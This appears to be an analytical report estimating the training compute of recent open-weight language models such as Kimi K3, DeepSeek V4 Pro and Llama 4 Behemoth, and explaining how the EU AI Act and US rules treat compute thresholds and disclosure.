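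It isn't clear when Mistral pre-trained Medium 3.5. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.0*, a page on the company's legal site, dates Medium 3.5 to 29 April 2026 and lists it as a "Model Version" in a family whose only "Base Model" is Medium 3.0, from May 2025. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0* uses the same two terms for an instruction-tuned model and its base model. So Medium 3.5 may continue from the 2025 weights, in which case the token count has to include the earlier training. In the launch announcement, Mistral says it trained the vision encoder, the part that processes images, from scratch, but doesn't say this about the rest of the model.

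On its legal site, Mistral labels Medium 3.5 a "General Purpose AI Model" and doesn't mention the systemic-risk category that European law applies to models above 1e25 FLOP. That could mean Mistral puts the model below the threshold. But it gives Large 3 the same label, so it may not distinguish the two categories on these pages.

Test scores are little help in estimating Medium 3.5's training compute, because it has a reasoning mode and Mistral built it for long coding tasks, two of the features that make such estimates unreliable. Mistral reports that it scores 77.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 397B A17B. Qwen uses only 17 billion parameters per token and would need 7.5 times as much training text to match Medium 3.5's compute. The comparison therefore gives hardly any information about how much compute either model took.

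Mistral is unlikely to fill the gap itself. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." Mistral's European summary for Ministral 3 8B says only that the model was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest of three bands on the form. The same answer for Medium 3.5 would establish a minimum of 7.7e24 FLOP, still below the European threshold. The company's newer flagship, described in Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4*, is a mixture of experts.

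### Epoch's search for models above 1e25

Epoch AI also used imputation in a larger effort to find every publicly disclosed model above 1e25 FLOP. It searched recent releases from leading developers, the top of benchmark tables, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights. It reviewed every recent release from seven companies it knew had enough chips (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance) and checked other developers more briefly.

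Epoch used benchmark scores to find candidate models from less familiar developers. A model became a candidate if it matched the lowest score on a common benchmark among three early models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. To find Chinese candidates, Epoch searched two China-focused leaderboards for models ranked above those known to be just under 1e25 FLOP, such as Yi Lightning and Llama 3 70B. It then estimated each candidate's compute by the best method available.

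The resulting list has 33 models. Epoch included eight of them without a numerical compute estimate, based on their performance and their developers' resources. Three of the eight, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, are video generators, which have no standard benchmarks. Epoch compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, whose reported compute is slightly under 1e25 FLOP, and included them because their videos looked better and their developers had plenty of chips. Epoch found no image, audio, biology or game-playing models at this scale.

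Inflection-2.5 is one of the debatable inclusions. Inflection AI said the model was trained with 40% of GPT-4's compute, or 8.4e24 FLOP by Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch raised this to 1.0e25, the reported figure for Inflection-2, because the newer model scores better. But a developer can improve a model's scores while using less compute, as Kimi K2 shows, so Inflection-2.5 may well belong below the 1e25 threshold.

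Another 22 models are probably under 1e25 FLOP, but Epoch couldn't confidently rule them out. For some, the estimate's confidence interval includes the threshold. For others, Epoch had too little information to estimate compute and relied only on the model's high ranking and well-equipped developer. If a few of these models are really above the threshold and a few of the 33 are below it, the errors partly cancel in the total, but those individual models are still misclassified.

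The census's list of models seems to date from about June 2025, although the description on its page is more recent. In that description, the database has over 3,700 models, while Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, last updated in September 2025, has over 3,000. The list includes Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, but not Grok 4, which came out on 9 July and which Epoch puts at 5.0e26 FLOP. *Data on AI Models* also dates the count of over 30 models to June 2025. Developers announced about two such models a month during 2024. At that rate, about 36 more would have appeared by December 2026, which is more than the census contains.

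Only three of the 33 models had downloadable weights in June 2025: Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B and Mistral Large 2, all of them dense. Grok 2 became the fourth that August. The search could have missed an open-weight model that used a lot of compute but scored poorly, especially if few people downloaded it and its developer wasn't one of the seven companies. The model most likely to be missed would be a dense one from a well-funded newcomer, though running a cluster large enough for 1e25 FLOP tends to attract attention.

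## Mixture-of-experts models and the 1e26 mark

Most of the largest open-weight models released since Epoch AI's June 2025 census have been mixtures of experts. The biggest has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, but it may well have taken less compute to train. There is no good evidence that any of them reached 1e26 FLOP.

### How 2.8 trillion parameters become 104 billion

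Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how much a model's total and active parameter counts can differ. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* gives the model's dimensions, which are enough to calculate how many parameters each part has.

The model has 93 layers, and 92 of them contain experts. In each of these, a router scores 896 experts for every token and sends the token through the 16 with the highest scores. An expert is essentially three tables of 3,584 × 3,072 numbers, so it has about 33 million parameters. Multiplying up gives:

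all routed experts: 33.0e6 × 896 × 92 = 2.72e12 parameters

experts one token uses: 33.0e6 × 16 × 92 = 4.86e10 parameters

The rest of the model, about 55 billion parameters, processes every token. It includes the attention layers and two "shared" experts in each layer. Adding these 55 billion to the two results gives 2.78 trillion parameters in total and 104 billion active. Both match Moonshot's figures and the counts from Rots's independent reimplementation of Kimi K3.

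Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, which comes to 6.25e11 FLOP per token for K3. If Moonshot had put 1,792 experts in each layer and still sent each token to 16, K3 would have had about 5.5 trillion parameters, but the compute per token would have been almost unchanged. Using K3's total parameter count in the 6ND rule would overestimate its training compute 27-fold.

The unused experts still take up memory. Experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between chips in every layer, and if the router sends more tokens to some experts, the chips holding the others sit idle. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes one way Moonshot limited the traffic. K3 compresses each token to half its width before sending it to the experts, so it can use 16 experts per token, twice as many as Kimi K2, without sending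 more data. These overheads don't appear in a FLOP count, but they can lower utilisation.

### Why developers moved to sparse designs

With the same training compute, a model predicts text better if it has more experts to choose from. The technical report *Kimi K2* describes how Moonshot tested this before training Kimi K2. Moonshot trained a series of small models that all used eight routed experts per token but differed in their total number of experts. To reach the same error, a model that used one expert in eight needed 1.69 times as much compute as one that used one in 48, and a model that used one in 32 needed 1.15 times as much. The gains were shrinking, and Moonshot stopped at 48 because greater sparsity would have complicated the infrastructure.

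These experiments used about 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP each, thousands of times less than the final run, so the exact ratios may not hold at full scale. The advantage itself probably does, since other developers have also found it and kept increasing sparsity.

Running the finished model also takes less compute, because each token it writes uses only the active parameters. To limit this compute further, Moonshot gave K2 half as many attention heads (parallel comparisons between tokens) as DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model it based the design on. Doubling the heads would have lowered the error by only 0.5% to 1.2%, but raised the compute for answering by 83% on texts of 128,000 tokens.

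Many of these developers also have much less compute than the leading American companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A company in their position can more easily get the memory to hold a trillion parameters than the compute to use all of them on every token.

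### Kimi K2 and other models with known token counts

Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32.6 billion are active, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 32.6e9 × 15.5e12 = 3.0e24 FLOP

K2's training compute is 8% of Llama 3.1 405B's. Calculating it from the total parameter count would give 9.7e25 FLOP and wrongly place K2 at the 1e26 mark.

Part of the 15.5 trillion tokens is text that a language model rewrote. Moonshot used rewritten text to train K2 on its best sources more than once without K2 memorising their wording. In a test, an early version of K2 answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly after ten passes over the original text, and 28.9% after one pass over ten different rewordings. The rule counts reworded tokens correctly, because K2 processed them like any others, but it leaves out the compute used to write them, which was probably small.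 A model the size of K2 would use about 1.3e23 FLOP to read a trillion tokens and produce a trillion more, or 4% of the compute for the training run.

The successor, Kimi K2.5, started from K2's weights. According to *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot continued pre-training with about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. This brings the total to about 30.5 trillion tokens and 6.0e24 FLOP. Counting only the second stage would miss half of that compute.

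The table applies the same rule to some other open-weight models whose developers published token counts. Qwen3-235B was the largest model in Alibaba's original Qwen3 release of April 2025, and Scout and Maverick are the two Llama 4 models that Meta released.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3e24 |
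| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 109 billion | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1e24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 400 billion | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2e24 |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8e24 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1,040 billion | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0e24 |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 1,040 billion | 32.6 billion | 30.5 trillion | 6.0e24 |

All six models were trained with less than 1e25 FLOP. Scout has about a tenth of K2's total parameters but took a third more compute to train.

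DeepSeek-V3 has the best-documented figure, because DeepSeek also published the chip time for pre-training, 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800s. At the chip's 16-bit peak, those hours would yield 9.5e24 FLOP, so the 6ND figure implies 35% utilisation. The result for Llama 3.1 405B is the same, but DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in the faster 8-bit format, so it used a smaller share of its chips' capacity.

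### How much text Kimi K3 may have seen

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026. TrendForce's *Kimi K3 Dominates Global Open-Source Models* (2026) dates the release of the weights to 27 July, the deadline given in Kimi's launch post. Moonshot released the weights under its own licence.

The summary table in Kimi K3's model card lists the number of layers, experts and parameters, but not the number of training tokens. Genaiassembling's account of the 47-page technical report and Chen and colleagues' guide to the architecture don't give tokens, total FLOP or chip-hours either. The active parameter count is known, so the uncertainty about compute comes almost entirely from how much text Moonshot used.

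| Training tokens | Point of comparison | Compute for K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | Kimi K2 | 9.7e24 |
| 16 trillion | European threshold | 1.0e25 |
| 30.5 trillion | Kimi K2.5, including K2 | 1.9e25 |
| 36 trillion | Qwen3 | 2.3e25 |
| 50 trillion | K2's ratio of tokens to active parameters | 3.1e25 |
| 61 trillion | Llama 3.1 405B's compute | 3.8e25 |
| 160 trillion | The 1e26 mark | 1.0e26 |

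K3 very probably passed 1e25 FLOP. Moonshot had already assembled about 30 trillion tokens for K2.5, and tripling the active parameters but training on half as much data would make little sense. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot also describes larger-scale pre-training as a priority in its report.

K3's training compute seems most likely to be 2e25 to 3e25 FLOP, but 4e25 wouldn't be surprising, so K3 may have overtaken Llama 3.1 405B as the open-weight model with the most training compute. Reaching 1e26 would have taken more than four times as many tokens as Qwen3 was trained on, and there is no sign that Moonshot had close to that much text.

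Training on very long texts could add to these figures. According to Oratis's notes on Kimi K3, Moonshot lengthened the training texts in four stages, from about 8,000 tokens to a million. K3 avoids much of the usual growth in attention compute because 69 of its 93 attention layers keep a summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. The other 24 make the full comparison, which adds only about 2% to the 6ND estimate at 8,192 tokens but roughly 300% at a million. If Moonshot trained on a trillion tokens at full length, the extra compute would be about 1.9e24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute for a run on 36 trillion tokens.

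### What Moonshot's chips could have done

Shortly after the launch, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had access to about 20,000 Nvidia chips through Alibaba, one of its largest investors. According to The Next Web, several of Bloomberg's sources identified them as H200s. An H200 has the same 16-bit peak as an H100, 989 trillion FLOP per second, so at 35% utilisation the cluster would perform:

20,000 × 989e12 × 0.35 = 6.9e18 FLOP per second

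At that speed, 1e25 FLOP takes 17 days and 1e26 FLOP takes 167 days. A run on 36 trillion tokens would take 38 days, which easily fits a July launch.

A run of 1e26 FLOP is harder to fit into the schedule. Even with all 20,000 chips and no time for post-training, Moonshot would have had to start pre-training by 30 January to finish by the day K3 launched. It also needed chips to serve users and develop other models. But it could have started in 2025 or had other clusters, so the schedule alone doesn't rule out 1e26.

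An Alibaba spokesperson called the alleged supply of H200s "completely groundless", according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs*. Alibaba did not deny providing 20,000 Nvidia chips, but it didn't say what type they were.

How much the denial matters depends on which chips they are. If they are H800s, which Moonshot used for K2, the estimate wouldn't change, because the H800 has the same peak speed as the H200. If they are H20s, a much slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules, each has a peak of 148 trillion FLOP per second, and the cluster would need 112 days for 1e25 FLOP and about three years for 1e26. Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena* says that Moonshot's own disclosures point to export-grade Nvidia chips and a second, unnamed supplier. The Nvidia chips could be either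 H20s or H800s, an earlier export version.

Moonshot may have had faster chips as well. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company in July of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 and using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The US bars the sale of these chips to Chinese companies. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), a ChinaTechNews staff article, reports the accusation as fact in its headline, but Kratsios said only "likely". A person familiar with Moonshot told Bloomberg that the company could get such chips through Southeast Asia, but didn't say whether it rented them, which is generally legal, or bought them.

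The accusation included no chip count, so it can't be converted into FLOP. A GB300 performs about 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an H200, so adding 8,000 of them would have doubled the reported cluster's capacity. The larger cluster would take 84 days to perform 1e26 FLOP, but Moonshot would still have needed the 160 trillion tokens.

*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing documents for 32 servers that Moonshot allegedly agreed to rent in August, after K3 was out. Moonshot disputes the documents. The alleged rental came too late to have any bearing on K3. It was also small, since 32 servers with the usual eight chips each have 256 chips, which would need about 14 years to perform 1e26 FLOP at 35% utilisation.

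Kratsios also accused Moonshot, without giving evidence, of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, five weeks before K3 came out. If Moonshot did train on Fable's outputs, it probably did so mostly in post-training. That would hardly change the estimate of K3's pre-training compute, but it would affect how much of K3's ability to attribute to that compute.

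### DeepSeek V4 Pro, Ergo and other recent releases

Two other large open-weight models from 2026 have fewer active parameters than K3, so they would need even more text to reach the same compute. The last column shows how much compute each would have used if its developer had trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did with Qwen3.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens for 1e25 | Tokens for 1e26 | Compute at 36 trillion tokens |
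|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.78 trillion | 104.2 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion | 2.3e25 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 30 trillion | 303 trillion | 1.2e25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 340 trillion | 1.1e25 |

Ergo and V4 Pro could each be above or below 1e25 FLOP, and the 6ND rule is accurate enough to determine which, given a reliable token count. Neither model is plausibly near 1e26. V4 Pro has almost 50% more total parameters than Ergo but would need slightly more training text to reach either threshold.

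V4 Pro's training compute is hard to estimate from its hardware. Observatory Agent Phenomenology, an online commentary on AI agents, noted in April 2026 that DeepSeek hadn't disclosed in detail which chips it used. The commentary said they might have been Huawei's Ascend chips, and outsiders know less about how well those perform in large training runs.

Kimi K3.1 Pro followed K3 in October, and Moonshot published its weights in November. If Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, as it built K2.5 from K2, its total compute is K3's plus the compute used in the later training. If that later training was modest, K3.1 Pro is also well short of 1e26 FLOP.

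Alibaba announced Qwen 3.8 Max on 3 August, according to TrendForce. It is less clear whether the model belongs in this section. Park, in *Chinese Open-Weight Frontier Compresses*, contrasts freely licensed "Flash" models from Chinese developers with "Max" models whose licences depend on the user's revenue. This suggests that Max models have downloadable weights, but it is weak evidence about Qwen 3.8 Max itself. The name "Max" also doesn't indicate the number of active parameters.

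Based on its planned chip time, the training compute of the Korean model A.X K2 should be below 1e25 FLOP, unless the run went well beyond the plan. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* lists 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, and a budget of about 70 days on 512 B200s. Each B200 has a 16-bit peak of roughly 2.25e15 FLOP per second, so the budget comes to about 2.4e24 FLOP at 35% utilisation, enough for 12 trillion tokens, and 7e24 FLOP at 100%.

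A much larger sparse model could reach 1e26 FLOP with an ordinary amount of text. Park mentions an unconfirmed training run at ByteDance for a model with 10 trillion parameters. If it had the same share of active parameters as K3, it would have about 375 billion active parameters and would reach 1e26 FLOP after about 44 trillion tokens. Nothing so far suggests that ByteDance would release the weights.

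### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta came closest to releasing a sparse model with a larger known compute figure than Llama 3.1 405B. In April 2025, it released Scout and Maverick and announced Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. Behemoth had nearly 2 trillion parameters, with 288 billion active, almost three times K3's active count.

Epoch AI's preliminary estimate for Behemoth is 5.2e25 FLOP. Meta said that the training data for Llama 4 came to more than 30 trillion tokens, and the 6ND rule gives the same result:

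6 × 288e9 × 30e12 = 5.2e25 FLOP

The estimate assumes that Behemoth itself was trained on 30 trillion tokens. Meta gave that number for the overall data mixture, and Scout and Maverick used quite different amounts. To reach 1e26, Behemoth would have needed 58 trillion.

Meta also disclosed that it trained Behemoth on about 32,000 chips at 390 trillion FLOP per second each. At that rate the chips would perform 5.2e25 FLOP in 48 days, so Meta had enough hardware for that much compute. But these figures don't confirm the token count without the length of the run.

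Meta seems never to have released Behemoth's weights. In May 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. In July The New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back after poor results in internal tests, and that Meta's new AI leaders had discussed abandoning it for a closed model.

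Meta used Behemoth as a teacher for the open model Maverick, which learned partly from the larger model's predictions. The figure of 2.2e24 FLOP is correct for Maverick's own training, but it excludes Behemoth's training, which may have used more than twenty times as much compute.

### Comparing sparse and dense compute

An operation in a sparse model counts the same as one in a dense model but usually adds more capability, though it is hard to say how much more.

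Moonshot claims that K3 has 2.5 times K2's scaling efficiency. Both models are sparse, and K3's greater sparsity probably explains little of the difference. K2 activates one in 48 of its routed experts for each token, and K3 activates one in 56. In Moonshot's earlier experiments, going from one in 32 to one in 48 saved only 13% of training compute, so this smaller step should save less.

The rest comes from other changes. Chen and colleagues attribute a factor of 1.25 to "attention residuals", which let each layer directly use the outputs of earlier layers. If the gains multiply, the new attention layers, the experts, better data and the training recipe together account for the remaining factor of 2. A dense model could also use several of these improvements.

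Comparing K2 with Llama 3.1 405B doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity either. K2 scores higher on Epoch's Capabilities Index with a thirteenth of the training compute, but it came out a year later and used a different training algorithm (Muon), reworded data and much more post-training. Moonshot says Muon alone clearly outperforms the usual algorithm at equal compute.

A fair comparison of dense and sparse models would train both with the same data, methods and compute, and choose the best size for each. The sizes should be chosen separately because a sparse model does best with fewer active parameters and more text than a dense one. Outside analysts who try to correct for this put the sparse model's advantage at around sixfold when it uses about one expert in 32. Their estimate is extrapolated from much smaller experiments and applies to how well the model predicts text.

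If the factor of six is accurate, K2's 3.0e24 FLOP is equivalent to about 1.8e25 FLOP in a dense model, which is less than half of Llama 3.1 405B's compute. By the same factor, K3's compute is equivalent to more than 1e26 FLOP if Moonshot trained it on at least 27 trillion tokens, which it probably did. So K3 may well be the first open-weight model that predicts text as well as a dense model trained on 1e26 FLOP using otherwise similar methods.

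The conversion factor is probably smaller for reasoning than for factual knowledge. Idle experts can store facts that are needed only occasionally, but they add no computation for the current token. In experiments, among small mixture-of-experts models that predicted text equally well, those with more active compute reasoned more accurately. A single factor would therefore be misleading, so it is better to report the actual FLOP and say that the model is sparse.

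### Reinforcement learning and the 6ND rule

The comparison also leaves out post-training, which used to take very little compute. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours for V3 in total, of which only 5,000 went into post-training. It later used 147,000 chip-hours, mostly for reinforcement learning, to turn V3 into the reasoning model R1. That is 5.5% of V3's pre-training time, and developers have since scaled up this kind of post-training a great deal.

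The 6ND rule doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because D counts the tokens of a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own training data, so each token used for training takes about 8 FLOP per active parameter, 2 for generating it and 6 for training on it. Tokens in attempts the developer discards still take 2 FLOP per active parameter. To estimate the total, an outsider would need to know how many attempts the model generated, how long they were and how many the developer used for training.

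To build K3, Moonshot trained nine teacher models with reinforcement learning, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort. It then distilled them into the single model it released. Producing that model took ten rounds of post-training in total.

According to genaiassembling, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in which the model could try out tasks, during training and evaluation. This allows a very rough calculation. If each sandbox served one attempt of 50,000 tokens and Moonshot trained on all of them, the compute would be:

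8 × 104.2e9 × 51.2e6 × 50,000 = 2.1e24 FLOP

That is about 9% of a pre-training run on 36 trillion tokens. Attempts of 500,000 tokens would take 2.1e25 FLOP in total, nearly as much as the pre-training. Both lengths are plausible for long programming tasks. The true figure could be outside this range, because some sandboxes were only for evaluation and some reinforcement learning needs no sandbox.

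The hardware formula is a poor substitute here because applying the usual 40% utilisation to the chip-hours would overstate the FLOP, possibly several times over. A chip that writes text one token at a time spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, so its utilisation can be far below the 30–50% typical of pre-training. Sandboxes also take time to run the model's code, and chips may wait for the slowest attempts to finish.

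If K3's pre-training used 36 trillion tokens, even the higher of the two estimates would bring its total to only about 4.4e25 FLOP. To pass 1e26 with the same pre-training, Moonshot would have had to use more than three times as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

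## What developers must disclose, and to whom

Moonshot hasn't published Kimi K3's training compute, but it may have had to report the figure to the European Commission. The EU's AI Act requires this of developers whose models exceed 1e25 FLOP, but it doesn't require them to tell the public. The American state laws start at 1e26 FLOP and don't require developers to publish the figure either.

### The European threshold and the duty to notify

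The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 1e25 FLOP to train it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies this rule. They don't bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, probably by mistake, since the document itself is dated 18 July 2025.

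A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes 1e25 FLOP, or after it learns that the model will. Developers allocate chips long before training, so the Commission expects an estimate before the main pre-training run starts. The notice must give the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3e25 FLOP, and explain the method. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking compute for as long as it works on the model.

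The developer of a systemic-risk model must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The developer can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced despite its compute, but must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 1e25 FLOP as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of the most advanced models.

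The Commission can change the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities.

### Why the open-source exemption rarely helps

Developers of freely licensed models don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities, prepare information for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption doesn't apply to systemic-risk models, so a free licence alone doesn't excuse the developer of a model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP from any of these requirements.

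Several of the largest open-weight models would fail the licence test anyway. The Commission requires a licence to let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying, and it rejects licences that require extra permission for commercial use or above a certain number of users. Commercial use of Mistral Large 2 requires a separate licence, and Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Grok 2 would probably fail too, because xAI bans using it to train other large models.

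### Two ways to calculate the figure

The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It describes two methods, a hardware-based approach that uses the hardware formula and an architecture-based approach that gives 6ND for large dense models. Operations count the same in every number format.

With a 30% margin, a model with a reported estimate between about 7.7e24 and 1.4e25 FLOP could be on either side of the threshold. Qwen2.5-72B and Pangu Ultra both fall in that range, although the actual uncertainty is smaller than 30% because their token counts are published.

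The two methods can disagree by far more than 30% when the developer has to guess utilisation. In one of the European Commission's examples, "Model H" has 1 billion parameters and took 370,000 hours on H100s, from which the Commission calculates 6.5e23 FLOP by assuming 50% utilisation. The size and hours match Llama-3.2-1B, but the 6ND rule gives only about 5.4e22 FLOP for that model, a twelfth as much. Utilisation would have to be about 4% for the smaller figure to fit the hours. Meta may have used the chips inefficiently, or the hours may include other work, such as running the larger models that this one learned from.

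The Commission also misstates when 6ND is accurate. A footnote allows the rule if the parameter count is well above a twelfth of the context length in tokens. Kaplan and colleagues' paper instead compares that twelfth with the model's width, which is far smaller than its parameter count. At a context length of 131,072 tokens, Llama 3.1 405B easily passes the footnote's test, yet attention would add about two-thirds to the compute per token. A developer who followed the footnote could leave out a significant part of its long-context training compute.

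### What counts towards 1e25

The European total covers more than the pre-training figures that developers usually publish. The Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Exploratory experiments that only teach the developer something |
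| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Earlier training of any weights the developer starts from or merges in | Training a parent model for distillation |
| | Training reward models, safety testing and recomputing activations |

If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. For a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, the figure reported to the European Commission could therefore be well above 6ND.

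Under the exception for distillation, Meta wouldn't have to add Behemoth's training compute to Maverick's. Moonshot might also be able to leave out the compute used for reinforcement learning on K3's nine teacher models, because the exception applies even when the teacher is a version of the same model.

*Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model, and using more compute when the model runs. The Commission's rule on earlier weights should cover much of the first three, but no threshold in the EU or the 2023 American order covers the fourth.

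### When a modified model becomes a new one

If the original developer keeps training a model, the Commission treats it as the same model and adds the compute together. Kimi K2.5's total would therefore include K2's compute. If another company modifies the model, that company becomes responsible for the result once it has used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3e25 FLOP, or 5.2 trillion more tokens, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

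A company that doesn't know and can't estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed limit of a third of 1e25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, or a third of 1e23 FLOP if it isn't. The new developer only has to document its own changes, but a modified systemic-risk model keeps that status.

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives a full calculation by the hardware method. Thomson Reuters made Thomson-1.0-Large by further training Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B, which has 17 billion active parameters. The company used Nvidia B200s, each with a 16-bit peak of 2.25e15 FLOP per second. The reinforcement learning rows include 32 chips that ran a separate model to grade the answers.

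| Stage | Chips | Hours | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 128 | 284 | 85% | 2.5e23 |
| Preference tuning (two stages) | 64 | 16 | 66% | 5.4e21 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 240 | 64 | 35% | 4.3e22 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 256 | 137 | 56% | 1.6e23 |
| Total | | | | 4.6e23 |

For the first row, the calculation is:

128 × 1,021,968 seconds × 2.25e15 × 0.85 = 2.5e23 FLOP

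An 85% utilisation is about twice what Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B. The figure may be the share of time the chips were busy rather than the share of peak speed, which the formula needs. The Commission's wording, "average percentage of GPU utilisation", makes the two easy to confuse. The percentages also come from training a smaller model. If utilisation in the first stage were 40%, the total would be 3.3e23 FLOP. These stages are far below the threshold in any case, because even 100% utilisation throughout would give only 7.1e23 FLOP.

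The total leaves out Alibaba's original training of Qwen3.5, which the Commission's rule on earlier weights would include. If Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens, as it did for Qwen3, that would add 3.7e24 FLOP. The sum would still be less than half of 1e25 FLOP.

The missing figure, which only Alibaba knows, matters more for the one-third rule, where it could determine whether Thomson Reuters becomes responsible for a new model. A third of 3.7e24 FLOP is 1.2e24, well above what Thomson Reuters used, so the company wouldn't become responsible. If it couldn't estimate Alibaba's compute, the fixed limit of 3.3e22 FLOP would apply, and it used fourteen times that much.

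### Who receives the information

| Recipient | What the developer provides | Does it include training compute? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Notice that a model passes 1e25 FLOP | Yes, with the method |
| EU and national authorities, on request | Technical documentation | Yes |
| Companies building on the model | Capabilities, limits and technical details | Not required |
| The public | Summary of training content | No, only broad bands for the amount of data |

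The public summary can occasionally show that a model passed the 1e25 FLOP threshold. Its highest band for text is more than 10 trillion tokens, so a model in that band certainly passed the threshold if it has at least 167 billion active parameters. K3 has 104 billion, so the summary alone could establish only a minimum of 6.3e24 FLOP.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can now request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and issue fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also have a model recalled from the market.

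Developers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This deadline applies to the developers of Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B and Mistral Large 2, and probably Grok 2, which xAI offered as a service before it released the weights. K3 came out in 2026, so its developer does not get the extra time.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. According to Mondaq, one set of requests went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of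 their training content. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission hasn't named any recipients, and a request doesn't imply a violation.

The Commission must keep business secrets confidential, so it could know K3's compute without the public learning it. The Commission also depends heavily on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the threshold assumes someone can reliably measure or report training compute. Checking a doubtful figure would require training logs or records of chip use.

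### The American rules

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 1e26 operations and to share their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 1e23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. xAI did most of Grok 3's pre-training while the order was in force, so it should have reported the run, but such reports weren't public.

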